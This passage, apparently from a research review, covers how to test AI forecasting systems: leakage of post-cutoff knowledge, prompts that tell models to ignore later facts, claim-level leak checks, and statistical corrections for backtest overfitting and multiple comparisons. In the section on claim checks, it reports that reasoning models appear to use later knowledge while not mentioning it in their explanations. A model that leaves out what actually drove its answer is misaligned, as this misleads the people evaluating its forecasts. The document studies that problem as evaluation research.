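Language models are also often overconfident, which has the opposite effect on the covariance. Even the copy trained on planted outcomes had a negative covariance until the researchers corrected its calibration and compared it with the other copy. In a test on real data, the result was significant with one correction method but not another. The paraphrase check can therefore suggest leakage but can't measure how much there is.

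### Models trained only on older text

Training a model only on text from before the as-of date avoids the problem altogether. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes an early series of such models, trained for finance. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that follow instructions, including one trained only on text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events for testing.

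Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web pages that a crawler had collected by the cutoff. A modern language model wrote the examples that taught the models to follow instructions. It had to base them on pages from the right period, and could use only words from the source page and a list of simple connecting words.

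Researchers can use models trained only on text up to a given date to measure how much later knowledge helps. Yan and colleagues had such models classify news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock. When they gave each year's headlines to a model trained only on earlier text, a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's rating predicted an extra return of 28.3 basis points the next day. With the 2024 model, which could have read about what followed, the figure was 33.0. A study by He and colleagues also found only modest bias in a similar task. Leakage may matter more for AI milestones, because people write far more about them than about the average stock's return on a given day.

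The DatedGPT models, however, are too weak to judge whether a new training method will work. They scored 23% to 24% on MMLU's exam questions, where guessing scores 25%. Ordinary models of this size do little better, so the main cause is their small size rather than the date limit. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours to train on an A100 chip. At the same efficiency, a larger model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 15 million hours, and a tester would need a separate model for every as-of date.

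### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A much cheaper approach is to tell a current model to use only what was known by a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that this worked for 82.5% of questions directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of questions where a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, in 2018 the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for 2020, but models told to ignore anything learned after 2018 often still answered 2021, although the pandemic wasn't in the question. Reasoning models succeeded on 48% to 72% of these indirect questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved results further with prompts that have the model recall relevant knowledge before it answers.

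Most forecasting questions are of the indirect kind. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models scored better on questions whose outcomes could have been in their training data than on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. The remaining 52% may overstate the leakage, because the first group resolved before April 2024 and the second after January 2025. Even a forecaster that had no information from after January 2023 might have done worse on the second group.

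Comparing models on the same questions avoids this difficulty. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. DeepSeek may have used general knowledge of late 2024 rather than the outcomes themselves, but the instruction should have stopped it from using either.

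Telling a model to assume an earlier date seems to work worst for events soon after that date. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave models an assumed date and asked them for the exact dates of surprising events that happened later. Without further guidance, GPT-4o revealed the true date 12% of the time when the assumed date was a year before the event, and 67% of the time when it was a week before. *ExAnte* also asked models to list notable computer-science papers published in a given year before a given day. With every model and style of prompt, at least 38% of the answers included a paper from after that day, and usually around 80% did. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones may do better. But a forecaster of AI research has to separate this month's papers from last month's, and these models were worst at that kind of distinction.

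Training might help where prompts fail. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models to stay within a date limit, and counts even a correct prediction as a failure if it relies on later knowledge. This reliance is hard to detect because a model can use later knowledge without mentioning it.

### Checking the claims behind a forecast

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a way to detect knowledge from after the forecast date in the reasons a model gives. The system splits the model's explanation into separate claims and searches for the earliest date each was public. It measures a claim's influence by adding that claim to different combinations of the others and averaging the change in the forecast. The leaked share is the influence of the claims that became public after the forecast date, divided by the influence of all claims.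 If three claims have influences of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first became public after that date, the leaked share is 50%.

They then used these checks to correct forecasts. The forecaster drafts an answer using date-filtered search, the system removes any claims that fail the check, and the forecaster looks for older evidence to replace them. It makes the final forecast from the approved claims alone. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, this greatly reduced the leaked share at a small cost in accuracy:

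| Model | Leaked share, search only | Leaked share, with checks | Brier score, search only | Brier score, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Another 827 questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so any real leak had to come from the search results. The leaked share was 17% to 19% with search alone and 3% to 4% with search and the checks. It was below 1% without search, which shows that the method rarely flags a leak when there is none.

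These figures cover only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models almost never mentioned later events when told to ignore them, yet had larger gaps between known and unknown questions than other models. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the same model also makes the final forecast. Restricting its prompt to approved claims doesn't remove anything from its weights. When they had Qwen3.5 review its own answers without search, the leaked share fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but the Brier score barely changed, from 0.195 to 0.201. The late claims may have had little effect on the forecasts, or the model may have kept using later information without writing it down.

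For AI research, claim checks are most useful for catching leaks from search, because papers have dated versions. They can't detect when a model has learned from its training data which method won and cites older papers that happened to favor that method. A tester could look for this by running the checked forecaster on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff. If its error still rises sharply at the cutoff, the claim checks have probably missed knowledge in the model's weights.

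## Why the best of many backtests looks too good

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 trading rules on one stock's price history, and none has any real merit. Some will still show a profit because they happened to buy before rises and sell before falls. If the analyst reports only the best rule, it will look like a discovery. A lab that reports only the best of 50 prompts has the same problem. Each version scored is a trial, and choosing a version because it did well on past data by chance is called backtest overfitting. It can happen even if no later information leaks into the test.

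Finance usually measures a strategy by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns

The excess return is what the strategy earns above a risk-free asset, such as a government note. If the excess return averages 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, the daily Sharpe ratio is 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of 0.79.

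Bailey and colleagues showed how easily luck can produce a high Sharpe ratio. They generated about four years of daily prices at random, so that no rule could predict them. They tried 8,800 versions of a rule that trades once a month, varying the day it trades, how long it holds a position, how large a loss it accepts and whether it bets on a rise or a fall. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other 8,799 versions gave a probability of less than 1% that the rule's true ratio was below zero.

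### The best score to expect from luck

If N independent scores follow a bell curve, the highest one will on average be m standard deviations above the mean, where:

m ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that a random draw falls below with probability p. For 100 trials, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so m is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. With one year of data, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 10 such strategies therefore has a ratio of about 1.57 on average, and the best of 100 about 2.53.

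The same formula works for idea pairs. A forecaster that flips one coin per pair has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n on n pairs. This is 7.5 percentage points on 45 pairs and 1.3 points on 1,585. So:

Expected best accuracy ≈ 0.5 + m × 0.5/√n

| Coin-flip forecasters tried | Best on 33 pairs | Best on 45 pairs | Best on 1,585 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 61% | 52% |
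| 100 | 72% | 69% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 74% | 54% |

The formula is slightly too high when N is small. For 10 trials the exact value of m is 1.54, which the table uses.

Using more test pairs lowers the best score expected from luck more than trying fewer forecasters does. On 45 pairs, cutting the number of forecasters from 1,000 to 10 lowers that score by 13 points, while keeping all 1,000 and using 1,585 pairs lowers it by 20. Bailey and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate a minimum length for a backtest. With five years of data, an analyst who tries more than 45 independent rules should expect the best to reach an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. For idea pairs, keeping the expected gain from luck down to d takes (m/2d)² pairs. A lab that tries 100 forecasters needs about 630 pairs to keep the gain to 5 points, and about 3,900 for 2 points.

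### Which published results luck could explain

Wen and colleagues' system was right on 29 of 45 NLP pairs (64.4%), and the best of about 25 coin-flippers would do as well on average. On the 33 unpublished pairs it was right on 21, as the best of 10 coin-flippers would be on average. Selection matters here only if the researchers chose the system for its scores on these pairs. They had a much better reason to choose it, because it was far ahead of the alternatives on the full test set. But even without any selection, a single coin-flipper would get at least 21 of 33 right 8% of the time.

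Selection can't explain the 77% on the full test set, which is more than 21 standard deviations above chance. The researchers would have needed about 10¹⁰⁰ coin-flippers to expect one score that high. Selection also can't explain the 77.1% that Mule and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored on 869 leaderboard pairs, which is 16 standard deviations above chance. Shortcuts could still have raised both scores. On the 52 pairs from 2025 or later, however, their best version was right on 30, which is what the best of five coin-flippers would get on average.

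Selection can also inflate human scores in a comparison. Wen and colleagues formed a panel from the highest-scoring expert on each topic, and it scored 60%. If five people had guessed by coin flip on about nine pairs per topic, picking the highest scorer on each topic would have given about 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that even the best experts had any skill at this task.

### When trials resemble each other

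The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but 100 prompts for one language model will mostly produce the same answers. Suppose every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ. Each score then has a part that all the trials share and a part of its own, and picking the winner selects only for the second part. The expected gain shrinks to:

√(1 − ρ) × m × 0.5/√n

If any two prompts with no skill agree on 87.5% of the pairs, their correlation is 0.75, and the gain from picking the best prompt is half as large as it would be with independent prompts. The best of 100 such prompts would score about 59% on 45 pairs instead of 69%. But the prompts also share some luck, which has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. On a lucky set of pairs, the 100 prompts could easily average 56%, and the best would then score about 66%.

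The random-price experiment shows the effect of correlation. With 8,800 independent rules and four years of data, the best Sharpe ratio should have been about 1.9. It was actually 1.27, which is what 100 independent rules would give. This is only one simulation, but a value below 1.9 makes sense because many of the rules are similar. For example, a rule that buys on the 11th trading day and holds for four days makes nearly the same trades as one that buys on the same day and holds for five.

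Analysts therefore often replace the number of trials with an estimate of how many were effectively independent. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into only 9 clusters. Using 9 as the number of trials lowers m from about 3.5 to 1.5, if the spread of scores stays the same. The chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was still below the threshold of 0.11. Such a large reduction gives the analyst a lot of freedom, since another clustering method could give 5 or 50 clusters.

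A strategy that beats the bar for independent trials needs no such estimate. In *VST* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for trading strategies, only 47 of 852 candidate portfolios beat that bar, including all 20 that the search selected. The candidates were correlated, so the bar was higher than it needed to be. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 20 portfolios' scores, although selection still inflated them.

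### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combined the correction for selection with one for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The result is a probability:

Deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR₀ = √V × m

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The other terms are:

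- **SR** is the winner's Sharpe ratio for a single period, such as a day.
- **SR₀** is the ratio that the best trial would be expected to reach by luck. It rises with the number of trials, which determines m.
- **V** is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The more the trials differ, the further ahead the luckiest one will be.
- **T** is the number of returns. The same lead over SR₀ is stronger evidence in a longer record.
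- **Skew** measures asymmetry. It is negative for a strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss. Such a strategy can look excellent until the loss comes, so negative skew lowers the result.
- **Kurt** (kurtosis) measures how often extreme returns occur. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for fat tails, which also lower the result.

For example, a strategy might have a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.08 over 1,000 days, or about 1.27 annualized. If it was the only trial and its returns follow a bell curve, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives 99.4%. If it was the best of 100 trials whose Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.0316, SR₀ is 2.53 × 0.0316 = 0.08, and the result falls to 50%.

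The shape of the returns usually matters less than the number of trials. With the same 100 trials, a winner with a daily ratio of 0.15 gets 98.6% if its returns follow a bell curve and 97.2% if they have a skew of −2 and a kurtosis of 10.

A short test record can make the bar impossibly high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 days of test data. The bar for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none of the paper's strategies came close.

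In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built the count into an AI agent that designs trading strategies. The agent logs every strategy it tests, and N and V are calculated from the log. The agent ran on two language models and tried up to 100 candidates in a search. The evaluation, which also included tests on later data, rejected every strategy that the agent found. It accepted simple passive investments, so it was possible to pass. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. Because deflation corrects only for luck, this strategy passed easily despite the leakage.

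### The same adjustment for forecasts

For a forecaster with accuracy A on n idea pairs, the corresponding calculation is:

Deflated accuracy = Φ[(A − A₀) / √(A(1 − A)/n)]

A₀ = 0.5 + s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of accuracy across all the trials. If nobody recorded it, 0.5/√n is a reasonable substitute for independent trials with no skill. An answer is either right or wrong, so the formula needs no separate terms for skew and fat tails.

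If the score of 64.4% on 45 pairs were the best of 10 independent trials, the bar A₀ would be 61.5%. The score would exceed it by 2.9 points, or only 0.4 standard errors, which corresponds to a probability of 66%. If the same score came from a single trial, the probability would be 98%. The score of 77% on 1,585 pairs would still be more than 20 standard errors above the bar after 1,000 trials.

One can apply the original formula to Brier scores by treating each question as a day of trading, with the baseline's squared error minus the forecaster's as the return. Suppose a forecaster beats the baseline by an average of 0.02 on 500 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its ratio is 0.10, which is also what we would expect from the best of 50 independent forecasters that are no better than the baseline. Skew matters here too, because a forecaster that assigns 99% whenever it is fairly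 confident will gain a little on most questions and lose heavily on a few, like the strategy with small gains and rare large losses.

The spread s includes real differences in skill. If a lab's log contains one very good model and several poor ones, s will be large and the bar will be too high for the good model. One broken prompt that gets nearly everything wrong has the same effect. Gencay left the planted strategy out of the log for this reason.

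### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach checks whether winning on part of the record predicts doing well on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability as the chance that the winner on the data used for choosing will rank below the median on other data. They estimate it as follows:

1. Put the results of every trial in a table, with one column per trial and the rows in order of time.
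2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. List every way of using half of the blocks to choose a winner and the other half to test it.
4. For each split, find the winner on the first half and its rank on the second.
5. Count the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median.

Suppose a lab has tried four prompts on 100 questions, in four blocks of 25. The table shows how many each prompt got right:

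| Prompt | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 17 | 11 | 12 | 59 |
| B | 12 | 13 | 17 | 14 | 56 |
| C | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 56 |
| D | 13 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 53 |

Four blocks give six splits:

| Choose on blocks | Winner | Test on blocks | Winner's rank out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | A | 2 and 3 | 3 |
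| 2 and 3 | B | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | A | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 1 and 2 | 3 |

The winner ranks third or fourth in four of the six splits, so the estimate is 67%. Choosing at random would give about 50%. Prompt A has the best total, but the lab has no good reason to expect it to beat the others on new questions.

Real uses need more blocks. Bailey and colleagues suggest 16, which give 12,870 splits. They say that analysts would customarily reject a result if the estimate is above 5%. For a monthly trading rule fitted to random prices, the estimate was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the estimate fell to 13%, although the best rule's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher (1.54 instead of 1.27). In simulations where they knew the right answer, the estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average and 10 at worst, and were nearly always too high.

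### Limits and criticism

Most of the splits don't follow the order of time. Of the six in the example, only choosing a prompt on blocks 1 and 2 and testing it on blocks 3 and 4 resembles what a forecaster has to do. In the reverse split, the prompt is chosen on later questions and tested on earlier ones, which is a problem in a field that changes quickly. A prompt that tells the model to favor reasoning models might win on questions from 2025 and fail on those from 2023, or the other way round, but only failure on the later questions matters to a lab today. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends always testing on later data, with a gap after the data used for choosing so that information can't carry over. But this produces far fewer splits, and Bailey and colleagues prefer their method partly because both halves of each split are the same size.

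The large number of splits can also make the result look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate an error of less than one point for 16 blocks, but their calculation treats the splits as independent. All the splits reuse the same 16 blocks, so if one unusual year dominates the record, it will affect every split.

Good forecasters can still produce a high estimate. If ten prompts for a strong model are all about 75% accurate, the winner on one half will rank roughly at random on the other, and the estimate will be near 50%. The lab learns only that it doesn't matter which prompt it uses. A forecaster with leaked answers will win on both halves, so a low estimate doesn't show that a forecaster is good. The lab can also lower the estimate by adding prompts that are sure to fail, since these push the median down. Or it could keep changing its prompts until the estimate looks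 good, which Bailey and colleagues call a gross misuse.

The usual alternative is to hold back part of the data for a final test. If a lab picks one winner and tests it once on questions that nobody has looked at, the score is fair however many versions it rejected. Bailey and colleagues' criticism that this method ignores the number of trials therefore goes too far, and their own example shows why. When they picked the best of many random price series on the first half of the data, its Sharpe ratio averaged 1.7 there and about zero on the second half, so the held-back data showed that the first result was luck. Their stronger objection is that researchers have often seen the held-back data, or remember how markets behaved in that period.

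Critics of the deflated Sharpe ratio have focused more on its inputs than on its mathematics. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that it is hard to know which looks at the data count as tests, whichever correction for multiple tests is used. For example, an analyst who drops an idea after glancing at a price chart has used the data without running a backtest.

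Researchers who use the deflated ratio can also reject strategies with real skill. The luckiest of 100 independent trials is more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean only about 5% of the time, but a deflated ratio of 95% requires a result about 4.2 standard deviations above it. Gencay calculates that confirming a moderate advantage in a strategy that trades infrequently can take decades of data, so some of the rejected strategies may have had a small advantage. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) argues that such scores are only as useful as the rule for accepting or rejecting a strategy, and that researchers should test how many good strategies the rule rejects.

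### Trials that nobody counts

All these methods require the number of trials, which published studies rarely report. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models and found none that corrected for the number of trials. One of the systems, FinMem, has a setting for how much risk to take, and its designers chose the value that earned the most during the test period. They also ran the system five times and reported a significance test. But repeated runs only average out the randomness in the model's output, so a setting that happened to suit that year's prices will have the same advantage in all five runs.

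In AI forecasting, prompts are the most obvious trials. If Wen and colleagues compared their ten prompts for the untuned models on the full test set, picking the luckiest would have raised that baseline by at most about 2 points, making their own system's lead look smaller. Each new model, reasoning setting and retrieval choice, such as how many papers to fetch or whether to summarize them, is also a trial. Wen and colleagues compared their search methods on 600 of the test pairs, and the one they chose was ahead by 11 points. Picking the luckiest of three equally good methods would have gained only 1.7 points.

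Decisions about scoring are easier to overlook. A researcher may drop "ambiguous" questions after seeing which ones the forecaster got wrong, or report accuracy because the Brier score was disappointing. Choosing when to end a test can add trials too. A team that checks its forecaster's score each week and publishes after a good run has chosen the best of many stopping dates.

Combining five prompts, three models, two search settings, two question filters, two scoring rules and two end dates gives 240 possible results. If the results were independent and the forecasters had no skill, the best would score about 71% on a test of 45 pairs. In practice the results would overlap a great deal, so the best score would be lower. A paper that reports one of these results may still describe it as a single test.

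Abandoned projects are the hardest trials to count, because no single researcher knows about all of them. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud that also depends on unseen failures. A manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. The same thing can happen without fraud. If 1,000 people made yes-or-no predictions about AI by flipping coins, about one would get the first ten right, and that person's forecasts would probably attract the most attention.

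AI agents can make the problem worse, since an agent may run dozens of backtests before a person sees any result. But an agent's trials are easier to record than a person's. In Gencay's system, the agent can test a strategy only through a tool that logs it, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A lab could similarly let its forecasters access the answers only through a scoring program that records every request.

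## Correcting for many comparisons and reused test sets

A complete log of trials lets a lab judge the best forecaster it tried. But a lab often has several good results and wants to know which to trust. Suppose it tests one forecaster on idea pairs from ten research directions, such as optimizers, data selection and robotics, and plans to use it only in the directions where it has real skill.

For each direction, the lab calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the forecaster had no skill. If the forecaster is right on 63 of 100 pairs, the p-value is about 0.006, because someone flipping coins would get 63 or more right 0.6% of the time. The probability that the forecaster has no skill is a different number, because it also depends on how common skilled forecasters are.

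By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But if the forecaster had no skill in any of ten independent directions, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A correction for this can limit either of two error rates:

- The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery, which here means crediting the forecaster with skill in a direction where it has none.
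- The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all the discoveries.

### Three corrections for ten tests

Suppose the second column below lists the ten p-values in order. The other columns show the limit each p-value must meet under three common corrections, all set at 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
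| 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has at most a 0.5% chance of a false discovery, so the chance of one or more false discoveries is at most 5%. Only the first direction passes the 0.5% threshold.

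Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here it stops at the second p-value, because 0.006 is above 0.05/9 (about 0.0056), so it keeps one direction, as Bonferroni does. It limits the same error rate as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer results. If the second p-value had been 0.0055, Holm would have kept two directions and Bonferroni would still have kept only one.

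The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05/10 by the p-value's rank, counting from the smallest. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and keeps that result and every smaller one. In the table, that p-value is 0.024 (its limit is 0.025), so the method keeps five directions. It would keep the second direction even if its p-value were 0.011, above its own limit of 0.010, because the fifth one passes.

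An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would keep the same five directions, but the method's limits get stricter as more directions fail. If the lab had tested another 90 directions and all of them had p-values above 0.05, the method would keep none of the hundred.

The Bonferroni and Holm methods are valid however the tests depend on each other. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent, as Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) explain in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*. Positive dependence roughly means that good luck in one direction makes good luck in the others more likely. This is plausible when one forecaster predicts related fields, but it could fail if two directions compete, because a bias toward one might improve the forecasts for that direction and worsen them for the other. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows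 any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, and would keep only the first direction.

A lab deciding where to use the forecaster would probably want to limit the false discovery rate. If one of the five directions is a mistake, the lab will waste some experiments there, but if it accepts only one direction, it may give up real skill in four others. A regulator deciding where companies may rely on the forecaster to predict dangerous capabilities would care more about the family-wise error rate, because a single wrong approval could leave a danger unnoticed. If the tests instead look for signs of danger, the regulator's worst mistake is to miss one, and a strict correction makes that more likely.

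### Does the best forecaster beat the baseline?

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced a test of whether the best of many forecasters beats a simple baseline. It starts by assuming that none of them does, and measures how large a lead the luckiest would have. For a lab that has tried 20 prompts on weekly questions for 100 weeks, the steps are:

1. For each prompt and week, subtract the prompt's Brier score from the baseline's. Average these differences over the 100 weeks and note the largest average, say 0.020.
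2. Create an artificial history of 100 weeks by drawing blocks of consecutive weeks at random from the real one. The same block may come up more than once, and every prompt gets the same weeks.
3. Calculate each prompt's average difference on the artificial history and subtract its original average. This removes any real lead and leaves only luck.
4. Note the largest result among the 20 prompts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these results that reach 0.020.

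If 180 of the 1,000 results reach 0.020, the p-value is 0.18 and the lab has little reason to think that its best prompt beats the baseline. Because it uses the same weeks for every prompt, the test also accounts for how similar the prompts are. Twenty nearly identical prompts will do well by chance in the same artificial histories, so the best of them needs hardly more improvement over the baseline to reach a given p-value than a single prompt would.

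The test draws blocks of weeks because scores in neighbouring weeks are related. A surprising model release might affect a forecaster's scores for a month. Drawing single weeks would break up that month, so the artificial averages would vary less than real ones and the p-value would be too low. White drew blocks of random length. The Python package arch, which runs the test, has a default length equal to the square root of the number of periods (10 weeks here), but its documentation recommends that users choose their own.

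White applied the test to forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He built a model from each combination of three of 29 indicators, 3,654 in all, and tested them on 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the baseline. Its p-value would have been 0.0036 if it had been the only model tested. Accounting for the search across all the models raised this to 0.204. The Bonferroni correction ignores how much the models overlap, so it would multiply 0.0036 by 3,654 and give a p-value of 1, the maximum.

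The test doesn't require anyone to keep all the forecasts. White's version updates the best score and the 500 artificial best scores after each new model, so a second team can continue the search without knowing which models the first team tried. Both teams have to use the same data, baseline and random draws.

White's test can miss a good forecaster when very bad ones are included. In step 3, subtracting each prompt's own average treats a bad prompt as equal to the baseline. If its scores also vary a lot, it will often produce the largest artificial result and raise the best prompt's p-value. In 2005, the economist Peter Hansen proposed a test of superior predictive ability that makes two changes. It divides each forecaster's lead by its standard error, so that erratic forecasters don't dominate. It also doesn't subtract a forecaster's average if that average is far enough below the baseline,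 which is about two standard errors for a few hundred periods. Adding bad prompts then raises the best prompt's p-value much less.

### The dispute over factors in finance

Finance researchers have argued for years about how strict such corrections should be. They look for factors, which are characteristics of a company, such as its size, that help predict its stock's return. To test a factor, they usually calculate a t-statistic, which is the factor's average return divided by the standard error of that average. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, and 3 to about 0.003.

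Harvey and colleagues collected 316 factors from 313 papers, nearly all with a t-statistic above 2. They estimated that 71% of all the factors researchers had tested were missing from the literature. After accounting for these, the t-statistic threshold was 4.0 under Bonferroni and 3.2 under the Benjamini–Yekutieli method at 5%. They concluded that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. They would accept a lower threshold for a factor that follows from economic theory, but still above 2.

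Later work seemed to support them. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* reports that Hou, Xue and Zhang re-ran 452 published factors and found that 65% failed to reach even a t-statistic of 1.96. McLean and Pontiff found that returns on 97 factors were 26% lower in data from after the original studies' samples, and 58% lower after publication. Investors trading on the findings may have caused some of the further fall after publication.

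Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, disagreed. They started from the 35% of factors that had passed in the study by Hou and co-authors and showed how the figure changed with each choice they made:

| Change | Share of factors that pass |
|---|---|
| Result reported by Hou and co-authors | 35% |
| Longer record, 15 more factors, different ways of building portfolios | 55.6% |
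| Leave out factors that the original papers had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Measure returns after adjusting for market risk | 82.4% |
| Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 75.6% |

They preferred another method, which estimates all the factors together and pulls each estimate toward zero. It also gave 82.4%, because evidence for one factor supported similar ones. Two of the three researchers work at AQR, an investment firm that may use such strategies, but they have published their data and code.

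The correction for multiple tests lowered the share by only 7 points, while the other choices raised it by 47. So the two sides disagree more about what counts as replicating a factor than about the threshold. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that nearly all published factors can be reproduced on their original data. It notes that a common explanation for the lower figure is that Hou and co-authors gave less weight to the smallest companies.

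Reproducing a result on the original data shows that the researchers calculated it correctly, but doesn't rule out luck. Evidence from later years and other countries is more informative. Jensen and colleagues found that factors with higher returns in the original data generally had higher returns afterwards, although the returns shrank somewhat more than their model predicted.

### What the threshold should depend on

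How many significant results are false depends on how many of the candidates were any good. Suppose forecasters with real skill have t-statistics that average 2.8, those without skill average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A limit of 2 then misses 21% of the skilled forecasters and a limit of 3 misses 58%. The share of accepted forecasters that have no skill is:

| Share of candidates with real skill | False discoveries above 2 | False discoveries above 3 |
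|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 35% | 6% |
| 1% | 74% | 24% |

If half of the candidates have skill, raising the limit to 3 removes very few mistakes but excludes many good forecasters. If only 1% have skill, even a limit of 3 is too low for most purposes.

Published results can't show which row applies. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) found that the t-statistics of published factors are almost equally consistent with 1% or two-thirds of all tested factors being false, because the failures that would settle the question were never published. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that publication bias inflates returns only slightly, and that a t-statistic limit of 1.8 is enough for factors that have already passed journal review. New factors haven't passed that review, so they could still need a higher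 limit.

A lab that logs its failures can estimate the share itself. When a forecaster has no skill, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half are above 0.5. In the ten-direction example, two p-values are above 0.5, which suggests the forecaster lacks skill in about four directions. Ten tests give a very rough estimate, but several hundred would give a useful one. A lab testing small changes to a forecaster that already works could then justify a lower limit than one testing hundreds of ideas generated by an AI agent.

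### When each score affects the next version

These corrections assume that the list of tests doesn't depend on the results. In practice, a lab scores a prompt, sees what helped, then writes another and scores it on the same questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why counting the versions is then not enough. After ten yes-or-no test results, a lab could have ended up with any of 1,024 versions, depending on those results, although it built only a few.

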